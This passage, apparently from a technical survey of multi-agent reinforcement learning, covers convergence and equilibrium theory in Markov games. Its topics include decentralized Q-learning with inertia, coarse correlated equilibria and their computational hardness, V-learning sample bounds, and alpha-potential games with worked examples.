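2. Because the other agents' policies also stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It estimates the value of its own actions by Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that needs only the state and the agent's own actions and rewards.
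3. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if the estimates show it to be nearly optimal. Otherwise it either keeps the policy anyway, with some fixed probability, or picks a nearly optimal one at random.

The fixed probability in the third step, called inertia, solves the problem of simultaneous switching. In the first section's game with actions A and B, simultaneous switches send the agents back and forth between (A, A) and (B, B). If each agent stays put half the time, there is a 1/2 chance in each phase that exactly one of them switches, which brings them to an equilibrium. The chance that they haven't reached one after ten phases is below 0.1%.

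In a weakly acyclic game, inertia and random choice give the agents a positive probability of following any best-reply path to an equilibrium, and once there, no agent has a reason to leave. Long enough phases and rare enough experiments therefore bring the long-run probability that the agents' policies form an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) studies a version in which the agents' phases don't have to start and end together.

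These guarantees don't cover the quality of the equilibrium. If both agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma start with random deterministic policies, have accurate estimates and use the same inertia, they reach conditional cooperation only 25% of the time. When play starts after mutual cooperation, this equilibrium is worth −10 to each agent, compared with −20 for mutual defection. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* notes that Arslan and Yüksel's method may not find the best joint policy even when all agents have identical interests.

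### Why every game has a stationary equilibrium

Fink's 1964 theorem, from the first section, needs no assumption about best-reply paths, but the equilibrium it guarantees may be mixed. Fink used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that can have several outputs for one input. The best-response map is of this kind because an agent may have several equally good responses.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a shorter proof based on policy gradient. It treats one projected gradient update by all agents as a function from the set of joint policies to itself. This function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the update leaves some joint policy unchanged. That policy is a stationary point, and the third section showed that stationary points are Nash equilibria if play reaches every state.

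So independent policy gradient always has somewhere it could stop, but it may never get there, as in matching pennies.

### One starting distribution or every state

Barakat and colleagues also distinguish two strengths of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium for a starting distribution $\mu$, no player can gain by changing only its own policy when play starts from $\mu$. A Markov perfect equilibrium meets this condition from every state, so it still gives sensible behaviour after a disturbance, such as a sudden traffic jam or a robot drifting off its planned path.

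Suppose agent 1 chooses whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and agent 2 gets 2. If it enters, agent 2 chooses at the next step between sharing the market, which gives both a reward of 1, and a price war, which gives both −1. When play always starts with agent 1's choice, it is a Nash equilibrium for agent 1 to stay out and for agent 2 to choose a price war if agent 1 enters. Staying out is agent 1's best response to the threat, and agent 2 loses nothing by making the threat because it never has to act. The equilibrium is not Markov perfect, because if agent 1 did enter, agent 2 would get 2 more by sharing than by starting a price war.

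As noted in the first section, the difference disappears for exact equilibria in ordinary Markov games if play reaches every state with positive probability. If play starts after entry 1% of the time, agent 2 gains an average of 0.02 by sharing, so the price war is no longer part of an exact equilibrium, though it is still part of a 0.02-Nash equilibrium. In general, if play starts in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, an average gap of $\epsilon$ allows a gain of up to $\epsilon/\mu(s)$ from that state.

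Barakat and colleagues extend these results to agents that maximise a concave function of how often play visits each state and action, rather than only a sum of rewards. Such a function can describe goals like exploring evenly or imitating an expert. Their proof that a Nash equilibrium exists for a full-support starting distribution carries over to this wider class, but their claim that a Markov perfect equilibrium always exists is false there.

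Even a single agent that moves freely between two states may lack a stationary policy that is optimal from both starting states. Let $d(1)$ be the agent's discounted share of time in state 1, and let its utility be $-(d(1) - 1/2)^2$, which is highest when it divides its time evenly. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first step makes up half of the discounted time. To maximize its utility from state 1, the agent must therefore leave immediately and stay in state 2 forever. From state 2, it must leave immediately and stay in state 1 forever. No stationary policy can do both, because the first requires staying in state 2 and the second requires leaving it.

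The proof wrongly uses the same derivatives of the utility function for two different starting distributions. These derivatives act as rewards, but they depend on the visitation distribution and therefore on the starting distribution. With ordinary rewards the derivatives are constant, so the argument is sound for standard Markov games.

### What coarse correlated equilibrium gives up

If a Nash equilibrium is too hard to find, one option is to ask for less. Let $\sigma$ be a probability distribution over joint policies. A mediator draws a joint policy from $\sigma$ and tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

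$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[J_i(\pi)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\big]$$

for every agent $i$ and every fixed policy $\pi_i'$. An agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger notion, no agent gains by changing its policy even after hearing the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both definitions, so both kinds of equilibrium always exist.

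The following one-shot game shows how much weaker the coarse version can be. Rows are agent 1's actions and columns are agent 2's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | −1, −1 |
| C | 3, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Action C gives an agent a payoff 1 lower than A does, whatever the other agent does, so no Nash equilibrium uses it. The game has three Nash equilibria: both agents play A, both play B, or both choose A or B with equal probability. Each agent's expected payoff is 4 in the first two and 2 in the third.

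Now suppose the mediator recommends B to both agents 25% of the time and C to both 75% of the time. Following the recommendations gives each agent an average payoff of 1. An agent that ignored them would get 0.75 by always playing A, 0.25 by always playing B and −0.25 by always playing C. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the agents play a dominated action three quarters of the time and receive half as much as in the worst Nash equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told to play C would gain 1 by playing A.

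The price-of-anarchy bound from the fourth section still holds for coarse correlated equilibria, because its proof uses only deviations to a fixed policy, and no player gains from such a deviation at a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

In one-shot games, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute by linear programming, but a Nash equilibrium is thought to be hard to compute. The two-player case is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but that no known algorithm can all solve in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, which most researchers consider impossible. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in Markov games is also PPAD-hard, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

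Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games, but *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that stationary ones are hard to compute in Markov games, even with two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium assigns each state a distribution over joint actions that may correlate the agents' actions but can't change over time.

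The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one agent acts in each state. There are no simultaneous actions for a shared signal to coordinate, so stationary coarse correlated equilibria and stationary Nash equilibria are the same in these games. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in turn-based games is PPAD-hard, so finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-hard.

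The accuracy at which the problem becomes hard depends on whether the equilibrium condition must hold from every starting state or only on average. If no agent may gain more than $\epsilon$ from any state, the problem is hard for some constant $\epsilon$. Averaging over starting states can shrink a large gain from one state by a factor of up to $S$, the number of states. For the average condition, the problem is provably hard when the allowed gain is proportional to $1/S$. Hardness for a constant average gain depends on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which is roughly that the problems behind these proofs stay hard even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints.

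Results for turn-based games do not settle whether correlation makes equilibria easier to compute when agents act simultaneously. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that computing a coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when both agents affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, even with two actions per agent and a fixed discount factor. The proof constructs incentives under which any equilibrium encodes the solution of a hard circuit problem, even if the agents' actions are strongly correlated.

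Requiring a stationary policy makes the problem hard. If policies may change over time, we can work backwards from the last step of a finite game. In the last step, each state is a one-shot game, and a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. The values of these equilibria then become part of the payoffs one step earlier, and so on back to the start. For a discounted game, we can cut play off once later rewards hardly matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards after the first 66 steps carry less than a thousandth of the total weight. A stationary policy has no last step to start from, because the values that determine the equilibrium at one step depend on playing the same equilibrium at the next.

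### V-learning

Working backwards requires knowing the game, and the linear programs grow with the number of joint actions. *V-Learning* (2021) avoids both problems in games with a fixed number of steps $H$. For every state and step, each agent stores an estimated value and runs a separate learning algorithm, which chooses among that agent's actions and performs well however the other agents behave.

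After every action, the agent updates the state's value using its reward and the estimated value of the next state, plus a bonus that encourages it to visit unfamiliar states. It doesn't need to see what the other agents do.

The agents' final policies are not an equilibrium. To obtain one, the agents replay their training in a coordinated way:

1. A shared random seed selects a past episode.
2. In the current state, the seed selects an earlier visit to that state, from before the selected episode.
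3. Each agent uses the action probabilities it had on that visit.
4. The episode containing that visit becomes the selected episode for the next step.

The agents therefore train independently and need to communicate only once afterwards, to share the seed. The resulting policy is not Markov, because an agent's action depends on which episodes the seed selected earlier as well as on the current state. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related method that learns in stages. It also obtains correlated equilibria with a learning rule under which no agent would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another.

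The main advantage of V-learning is that the number of samples it needs depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, $A_{\max}$, and not on the number of joint actions. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) compares it with other methods, including a central learner by Liu and colleagues, an earlier algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues that finds Markov policies, and a method by Song and colleagues for Markov potential games. The last column of the table below gives the bounds for ten agents with two actions each, ten states, ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bounds omit constants and logarithms, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

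| Equilibrium and method | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated, non-Markov (V-learning) | $H^5SA_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ | 200 million |
| Correlated, non-Markov (V-learning) | $H^5SA_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$ | 400 million |
| Coarse correlated, Markov (Daskalakis and colleagues) | $H^{11}S^3A_{\max}/\epsilon^3$ | 200 quadrillion |
| Coarse correlated, Markov (Cui and colleagues) | $H^6S^2A_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ | 20 billion |
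| Nash, any game (central learner) | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ | 100 billion |
| Nash, Markov potential games (Song and colleagues) | $n^2H^4SA_{\max}/\epsilon^3$ | 20 billion |

The central learner's bound covers the number of samples it needs but not its computing time. After estimating the game accurately, the learner still has to solve a PPAD-hard problem to find a Nash equilibrium. Song and colleagues' method avoids this problem because a potential lets agents improve one at a time.

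*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games where an agent's reward depends on the others only through an aggregate of their actions, such as total traffic. Despite this extra structure, the paper's bound has the same form as V-learning's general bound. The paper leaves learning a Nash equilibrium in these games as an open question.

### The limits of independent no-regret learning

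An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by using the best fixed policy throughout, given what the others did. In one-shot games, each agent can use a simple algorithm that makes its average regret tend to zero. If all agents do so, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium without a shared random seed.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, show that this doesn't extend to Markov games. They consider games with a fixed number of steps in which agents randomise independently within each episode. The fixed policy used to measure regret may depend on the whole history of an episode. Under these conditions, the following algorithms cannot guarantee every agent an average regret that tends to zero:

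| Agents | Policies played | Is the game known? | Impossible algorithm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | Yes | Polynomial-time | PPAD ≠ P |
| 3 | Any, including history-dependent | Yes | Polynomial-time | PPAD is not contained in RP |
| $m$ | Any, including history-dependent | No | Fewer than $2^{\Omega(m)}$ episodes | None |

P and RP are the classes of problems that deterministic and randomised algorithms, respectively, can solve in polynomial time. The last result holds even with unlimited computing power, but it does not rule out efficient learning from samples when the number of agents is small. All three results apply even when a central algorithm chooses everyone's policies, so the hardness is not caused by poor coordination between the learners.

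History-dependent deviations are essential to these results. Suppose two players play ten rounds of matching pennies per episode, and the second player shows only heads in odd episodes and only tails in even ones. A fixed Markov policy for the first player wins nothing on average, because it plays the same way in both kinds of episode. With a history-dependent policy, the first player can infer the second player's coin from the first round's result and then win the other nine. If regret counts only Markov deviations, efficient algorithms exist, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge in discussing earlier work by Erez and colleagues.

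The proof uses this kind of inference to find Nash equilibria. Suppose a game repeats a hard one-shot game many times, and a learning algorithm produces a short list of joint policies for it with low regret. A deviating agent could work out from the early rounds which joint policy is in use and respond to it in later rounds. If even this deviation gains almost nothing, the agents must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in some round. A fast learning algorithm would therefore give a fast way to compute Nash equilibria.

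V-learning is consistent with this result because its guarantee applies only to the correlated policy that the agents assemble after training. During training, the agents play independent Markov policies. Since V-learning runs in polynomial time, the two-agent result implies that in some games at least one agent's regret does not vanish under these policies, assuming PPAD ≠ P.

Markov potential games are an exception to the worst case. The fourth section gave bounds on the Nash regret, which lets the deviating agent choose a new best response in every round. Ordinary regret allows only one policy for the whole run, so it can't be larger:

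$$\max_{\pi_i'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^{(t)}) - J_i(\pi^{(t)})\big] \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{\pi_i'}\big[J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^{(t)}) - J_i(\pi^{(t)})\big].$$

Allowing history-dependent deviations doesn't change this. In each round the other agents use fixed Markov policies, so some Markov policy is a best response. Therefore, when a potential exists, agents that run independent policy gradient with exact gradients have vanishing regret without a shared seed.

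## Games that are close to having a potential

Weighted and ordinal potentials keep the direction of each agent's gain but not its exact size. Guo and colleagues instead relax the definition by requiring the function to match the size of every gain to within an error $\alpha$. A similar error appears in the sixth section, for agents that act on a short window of observations.

### The smallest possible error

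Take any function $\Psi_s(\pi)$ of the starting state and the joint policy. Its error is the largest mismatch between its own change and the deviating agent's gain:

$$\max_{s,\,i,\,\pi_i,\,\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} \Big|\big[\Psi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Psi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big] - \big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\big]\Big|.$$

The game's $\alpha$ is the smallest error any function achieves, and a function that achieves it is an $\alpha$-potential function. Markov potential games are those with $\alpha = 0$.

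Every finite Markov game has an $\alpha$, because even a constant function has a finite error. A constant never changes, so its error is the largest change an agent can make to its own value by changing its policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, this error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

That some function achieves the smallest error is less obvious, since there could be an endless sequence of functions, each slightly better than the last. Guo and colleagues rule this out by considering only functions that share a bound on their size and a limit on how abruptly they vary with the policies. Any sequence of such functions has a convergent subsequence, and the error varies continuously with the function, so a best function exists.

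A joint policy that maximises an $\alpha$-potential function from every starting state is an $\alpha$-Nash equilibrium, because no deviation raises the function and an agent's gain exceeds the function's change by at most $\alpha$. If the joint policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, an agent can gain at most $\alpha + \epsilon$ by deviating. A joint policy that maximises the function from every starting state may not exist. Averaging the function over a starting distribution avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers only an agent's average gain over that distribution.

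Every finite game is an $\alpha$-potential game for some $\alpha$, so the label is informative only if we know $\alpha$. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies $\alpha$ by 10, so we have to compare $\alpha$ with the range of the agents' values.

### Loops give a lower bound

The closed-path test from the fifth section can also measure how far a game is from having a potential. Suppose a loop has $k$ deviations and the deviating agents' gains sum to $I$. Any function $\Psi$ returns to its starting value at the end of the loop, so its changes sum to zero. The $k$ mismatches therefore sum to $I$ in absolute value, and at least one of them is $|I|/k$ or more. This holds for every function, so

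$$\alpha \ge \frac{|I|}{k}.$$

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$, the loop in the fifth section has four steps and a total of 27, so $\alpha \ge 27/4 = 6.75$. For comparison, the game's values lie between −30 and 0.

Another loop gives a stronger bound. Agent 1 switches between cooperating conditionally and always cooperating, while agent 2 switches between always cooperating and the reverse rule of cooperating only when the last step was not mutual cooperation. The four gains are 0, 5.3, 17.5 and 17, which sum to 39.8, so $\alpha$ is at least 9.9.

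The discounted sum of the one-shot potential $\phi$ is a poor choice of potential here, though it is the obvious candidate. In the first step of the loop in the fifth section, this sum fell by 19 while agent 1 gained 8, a mismatch of 27. A constant function does better, with an error of about 19.5.

With two agents, loops also bound $\alpha$ from above. Fix a reference policy $\bar\pi_2$ for agent 2, and for each starting state let

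$$\Psi(\pi_1,\pi_2) = V_1(\pi_1,\bar\pi_2) + V_2(\pi_1,\pi_2) - V_2(\pi_1,\bar\pi_2).$$

When agent 2 deviates, only the middle term changes, so $\Psi$ matches its gain exactly. When agent 1 deviates, the mismatch is the total around a four-step loop in which agent 2 switches between $\pi_2$ and $\bar\pi_2$. Averaging $\Psi$ with the function that swaps the agents' roles halves this mismatch and gives agent 2 one of the same kind. If $M$ is the largest total around any four-step loop, then

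$$\frac{M}{4} \le \alpha \le \frac{M}{2}.$$

Four games from earlier sections show how much $\alpha$ can vary, again with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Game | Loop total | Lower bound on $\alpha$ | Upper bound on $\alpha$ | Function that gives the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 39.8 | 9.9 | 19.5 | A constant |
| Exclusive-or game | 72 | 18 | 18 | A constant |
| Battle of the sexes | 27 | 6.75 | 13.5 | Discounted sum of $\phi - 0.5$ in $s_0$ |
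| Copying game | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Half of agent 1's value from the first state |

In the exclusive-or game, where the agents compete over the next state, no function comes closer to being a potential than a constant does. In the other games, a large $\alpha$ does not mean that an equilibrium is hard to reach. The prisoner's dilemma has an exact deterministic equilibrium, the battle of the sexes has an ordinal potential, and independent policy gradient converges in the copying game.

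Derivatives also give a bound on $\alpha$. As shown in the fifth section, the total around a loop is the integral of the difference between the two agents' mixed second derivatives. If each agent controls one number between 0 and 1 and these derivatives never differ by more than 0.2, then no four-step loop sums to more than 0.2, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.1.

*An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2024) develops this approach for games in continuous time. According to Etesami, it characterises approximate potentials through asymmetries in second derivatives and applies the result to stochastic differential games, in which random noise continuously disturbs the state. Plank and Zhang's asymmetry measure $C_Q$, from the sixth section, comes from the same framework.

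### Near-team games

In a team game, all agents receive the same reward $r(s,a)$. Guo and colleagues study a perturbed version in which agent $i$ receives $r(s,a) + \xi_i(s,a)$, where the private part $\xi_i$ never exceeds $\kappa$ in absolute value. They prove that

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous, because values lie between 0 and 10, so even a constant function has an error of at most 10.

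A shorter argument gives a useful bound. Let $\Psi$ be the team's value, the expected discounted sum of $r$. Agent $i$'s value differs from $\Psi$ only by the discounted sum of $\xi_i$, which is at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value under any joint policy. A deviation can therefore change the difference by at most twice this amount:

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, the bound falls from 20 to 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it falls from 2,000 to 20, where values can be as large as 100. The original proof contains the inequality used here, but applies it only after comparing the two values one step at a time, which adds the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

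No better bound holds for all such games. If two agents repeatedly play matching pennies for stakes of $\kappa$, the team reward is zero and the four-step loop sums to $8\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so $\alpha$ is exactly $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The shorter bound also helps to explain why Guo and colleagues found, in a three-agent game with $\kappa = 0.1$, that their numerical estimate of $\alpha$ grew much more slowly with $\gamma$ than their formula.

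### Markov congestion games

In a Markov congestion game, agents play a congestion game at every step, and the next state depends on how many of them use each resource. For example, a road might need repairs sooner if more drivers use it. The one-shot game at each state has a potential, Rosenthal's sum, but the discounted sum of these potentials need not be a potential for the Markov game, because agents can influence the state.

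Guo and colleagues give each of $n$ agents a share $1/n$ of the total demand and scale its reward by $1/n$ as well. Suppose that a change in the resources' shares of demand, added up over resources, changes the probability of any next state by at most $\zeta$ times as much. If $S$ and $E$ are the numbers of states and resources, they prove that

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\,\zeta\,\gamma\,S\,E\,\Psi_{\max}}{n\,(1-\gamma)},$$

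where $\Psi_{\max}$ is the largest value of the discounted Rosenthal sum, also scaled by $1/n$.

The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, but each agent's reward shrinks at the same rate, so a small bound doesn't by itself show that a large congestion game nearly has a potential. For example, with 100 drivers, two roads, two states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and unscaled rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.72, but no driver's value can exceed 0.1. With 1,000 drivers, the bound is 0.072 and the maximum value is 0.01. In this example, the formula gives a tighter bound than using a constant function as the potential only if $\zeta$ is below about 0.014, regardless of the number of drivers.

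A change of state affects every driver, and Rosenthal's sum includes all of these effects. One driver among 1,000 hardly changes the state, but the small effects on all 1,000 drivers can add up to as much as that driver personally gains or loses. The driver's own reward includes only a thousandth of that total.

### Estimating alpha with a linear programme

These bounds both start from a particular candidate for the potential. Guo and colleagues also describe a way to search for a better one. They restrict the search to the narrower form from the second section, in which the potential is the expected discounted sum of some function $\phi(s,a)$. Let $m_s^{\pi}(s',a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agents play $a$ in state $s'$ when play starts in $s$. The problem is to choose $\phi$ and a number $y$ so that $y$ is as small as possible and

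$$\Big|\sum_{s',a}\big(m_s^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s',a) - m_s^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s',a)\big)\big(\phi(s',a) - r_i(s',a)\big)\Big| \le y$$

for every starting state, every agent and every unilateral deviation.

The battle of the sexes shows how the search can reduce the error. When A always plays 0, B receives a dummy term of −2 per round, and B can change the expected discounted number of rounds from 1 to 10. The discounted sum of the one-shot $\phi$ therefore has an error of $2 \times 9 = 18$. In the corresponding case for A, the dummy term is 1 and the mismatch is 9. Subtracting 0.5 from $\phi$ in every round changes the leftover terms to −1.5 for B and 1.5 for A, so both mismatches become $1.5 \times 9 = 13.5$.

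For fixed policies, the constraint is linear in $\phi$ and $y$, so this is a linear programme. It is semi-infinite because it has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. In a one-shot game, checking every joint action gives a finite programme, but the fifth section showed that checking only deterministic policies is not enough in a Markov game.

The algorithm draws pairs of joint policies at random. If a pair violates its constraint, the algorithm adjusts $\phi$ and $y$ to reduce the violation, with a penalty that grows over time. Otherwise it lowers $y$ slightly. In the limit it finds a solution with probability 1, but after finitely many draws $y$ may still be too low, because the algorithm may not have drawn the pairs with the worst deviations.

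This caveat matters for one of the paper's examples, a version of the third section's game with eight agents, four facilities and a separate congested state for each facility. Each agent at facility A, B, C or D receives 1, 2, 4 or 6 times the number of agents there, respectively. If more than four agents use a facility, it is congested from the next step, and everyone there loses 100 per step until at most two remain. Guo and colleagues fixed $\phi$ at Rosenthal's sum and found that $y$ converged to zero, so they suggest that the game may be a Markov potential game for some parameters.

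A loop shows that it is not one for the parameters they used, which include $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose all facilities start uncongested, four agents always choose A, and two always choose D. Agent 1 starts at B and agent 2 at C.

| Step | Effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent 1 moves to A | A becomes congested after one step | −9,600 |
| 2. Agent 2 adopts a rule of joining A whenever A is congested | It loses 98 per step from then on | −9,702 |
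| 3. Agent 1 returns to B | A stays uncongested | 9,501 |
| 4. Agent 2 returns to always choosing C | Its rule never applied | 0 |

The gains sum to −9,801, so $\alpha$ is at least 2,450, in a game whose values range from about −9,850 to 4,000. As in the copying game, the potential fails because one agent's policy responds to a state that another agent controls.

### How the error enters the gradient proof

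The convergence proof for exact potentials relies on every update raising $\Phi$. With an alpha-potential function, an update can raise the agents' own values and still lower $\Phi$.

To see by how much, split a simultaneous update by $n$ agents into $n$ separate moves and $n(n-1)/2$ interactions between pairs. Replacing the change in $\Phi$ from one separate move with the moving agent's gain causes an error of at most $\alpha$. An interaction is the difference between two unilateral changes by the same agent, one before and one after the other agent moves, so it causes an error of at most $2\alpha$. The total is

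$$n\alpha + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,2\alpha = n^2\alpha.$$

Guo and colleagues obtain the same $n^2\alpha$, but their proof slips by comparing $\Phi$ with one agent's value while other agents also change their policies, which the definition does not allow. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, $\alpha$ is zero, but when both agents switch to defection, $\Phi$ rises by 2 and each agent's payoff falls by 1. The split above avoids this slip because it compares $\Phi$ only with the value of the agent whose policy changes.

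Because of this loss, the proof cannot guarantee that the largest available gain, $g$, shrinks to zero. An update raises $\Phi$ by an amount proportional to $g^2$, minus at most $n^2\alpha$. Once $g$ is small enough for the second term to dominate, the proof no longer guarantees that $\Phi$ increases. This threshold for $g$ is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, so halving it requires an $\alpha$ four times smaller.

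For projected Q-ascent, the method of Ding and colleagues from the fourth section, Guo and colleagues bound the average Nash regret after $T$ updates by a constant times

$$\frac{\min(D,S)^2\sqrt{n A_{\max}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{C}{T} + n^2\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the range of the potential. With $\alpha = 0$, this is one of the bounds for exact potentials. A second bound depends less on the number of states, but its floor is proportional to $\alpha^{1/4}$.

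For the tiny game from the third section, with two agents, two states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the floor in the displayed bound is about $16{,}000\sqrt\alpha$, ignoring the constant factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, no gain can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $\alpha$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. At a joint policy that maximises $\Phi$, no agent can gain more than $\alpha$. Most of the floor therefore comes from the analysis of learning, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds can be loose.

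A second algorithm in the same paper, sequential maximum improvement, computes a smoothed best response for every agent in every state in each round. This response gives an action a probability proportional to $e^{\tilde Q/\tau}$, where $\tilde Q$ is the action's value in a game that also rewards randomness and $\tau$ controls the amount of smoothing. Only the agent with the largest improvement changes its policy, and only in the state where that improvement occurs. The possible loss per round is then $\alpha$ instead of $n^2\alpha$, but the agents have to compare their improvements, so they do not learn independently.

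The simulations tested both algorithms on two games with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the game with four facilities, when only D was congested, two agents went to D, few enough for it to recover, and four went to C. In the other game, 16 agents voted on a project that gave every agent a reward of 1 if at least half approved. Sequential improvement converged faster in the facility game, and projected Q-ascent converged faster in the voting game.

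The voting game is further from a team game than one would expect from its parameter $\kappa = 0.1$. Under the stated formula, the first agent can receive a private reward of up to 1, as much as the team's reward, for voting in line with the current level of excitement about the project. The convergence plots show the distance to the final policies, not how much an agent could gain by deviating.

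### Learning from realised costs

The guarantees above assume exact action values. Etesami, who uses costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, assumes only that agents see the state, their own actions and their own realised costs. The agents use a version of the natural policy gradient that keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, which limits the noise in their estimates.

In the episodic version, all agents hold their policies fixed until they have visited every state a set number of times, and then update together. After $T$ such episodes, with high probability, the average Nash regret is at most the sum of four terms:

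| Source | Size of the term |
|---|---|
| Limited number of episodes | Proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Bias $b$ in the agents' estimates | Proportional to $b^{2/3}$ |
| Lack of an exact potential | Proportional to $\alpha^{1/6}$ |
| Agents' influence on the next state | Proportional to $L(1+L)/(1-\gamma)$, where $L = \gamma\delta_P/(1-\gamma)$ |

The number $\delta_P$ is the most that one agent can shift the probability distribution of the next state by changing its action, on a scale from 0 to 1.

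Etesami emphasises that the bound contains no distribution mismatch coefficient. Earlier proofs multiply by this coefficient, which is the largest ratio between the visitation distributions before and after a deviation. The last term of this bound instead adds the difference between those distributions, which is small if no agent has much influence on the state.

Unlike a mismatch coefficient, this term does not shrink as the agents keep learning. Ignoring constant factors, it is below the largest possible gain, $1/(1-\gamma)$, only if $L$ is below about 0.62. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this requires that no agent can shift the next state's distribution by more than 0.07. If one agent can decide the next state alone, the term is 900, while the largest possible gain is 10. The bound is then uninformative even when all agents have identical costs and $\alpha = 0$. The result therefore suits large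 systems in which each agent has little influence.

Because the third term scales with the sixth root of $\alpha$, halving it requires an $\alpha$ 64 times smaller. Even when $L$ is small, the term is informative only if $\alpha$ is below roughly $1/(n^3A_{\max}^2)$, which is 0.00025 for ten agents with two actions each.

The $T$ in the rate $T^{-1/4}$ is the number of episodes, and more accurate learning needs longer episodes. The rate is $N^{-1/6}$ in the number $N$ of individual steps of play, so halving the first term takes 64 times as many steps.

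In the fully online version, every agent updates its policy after each step, in the state it has just visited, using a running average of its estimates. The average always lags because the other agents' policies keep changing, including in states the agent has not visited recently. Etesami bounds this lag and obtains a rate of $T^{-2/15}$, where $T$ now counts steps, plus fixed terms like those above. Halving the part that shrinks takes about 180 times as many steps.

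The general online analysis amplifies $\alpha$ as the agents track their changing targets. Etesami avoids this amplification when the approximate potential has the narrower form, a discounted sum of some function of the state and joint action. The agents can then estimate the advantages of the potential itself. If no agent can improve the potential by more than $\epsilon$, none can improve its own value by more than $\epsilon + \alpha$.

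### Congestion with separate resources

Etesami applies the theory to independent-resource Markov congestion games. Each resource has its own state, and the states evolve independently given the number of users on each resource. The class comes from *Learning in congestion games with bandit feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), whose algorithm requires resetting the game between episodes and a central computer to find an approximate equilibrium of a large one-shot game at every update. Etesami's method requires neither. Its regret falls as $T^{-2/15}$, down to a floor that disappears as agents' influence on the resources goes to zero.

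The main application is job scheduling. Several job owners each decide where to send their jobs, aiming to minimise their own delay. The machines are the resources, and a machine's state can describe its queue or its current processing speed. Owners see only their own delays and all update at the same time, without a central scheduler. The theorem bounds how much any owner could still gain by changing its dispatching policy.

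An owner's influence has to be very weak for the general episodic bound to be useful. Suppose one more job on a machine raises the chance that the machine becomes slow by 1 percentage point. Moving a job affects two machines, so $\delta_P$ is at most 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is then at most 0.18, and the last term in the bound is about 2.1, ignoring constant factors. This is about a fifth of the range of total discounted costs, which can reach 10.

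### Matching slopes as well as gains

A function's gradient can be far from the agents' gradients even when $\alpha$ is small. Suppose an agent's value is $x$, and $\Psi = x + 0.005\sin(1000x)$. Changes in $\Psi$ differ from changes in the value by at most 0.01, but the slope of $\Psi$ ranges from −4 to 6 while the slope of the value is always 1. An agent that takes small steps to raise its value will often lower $\Psi$.

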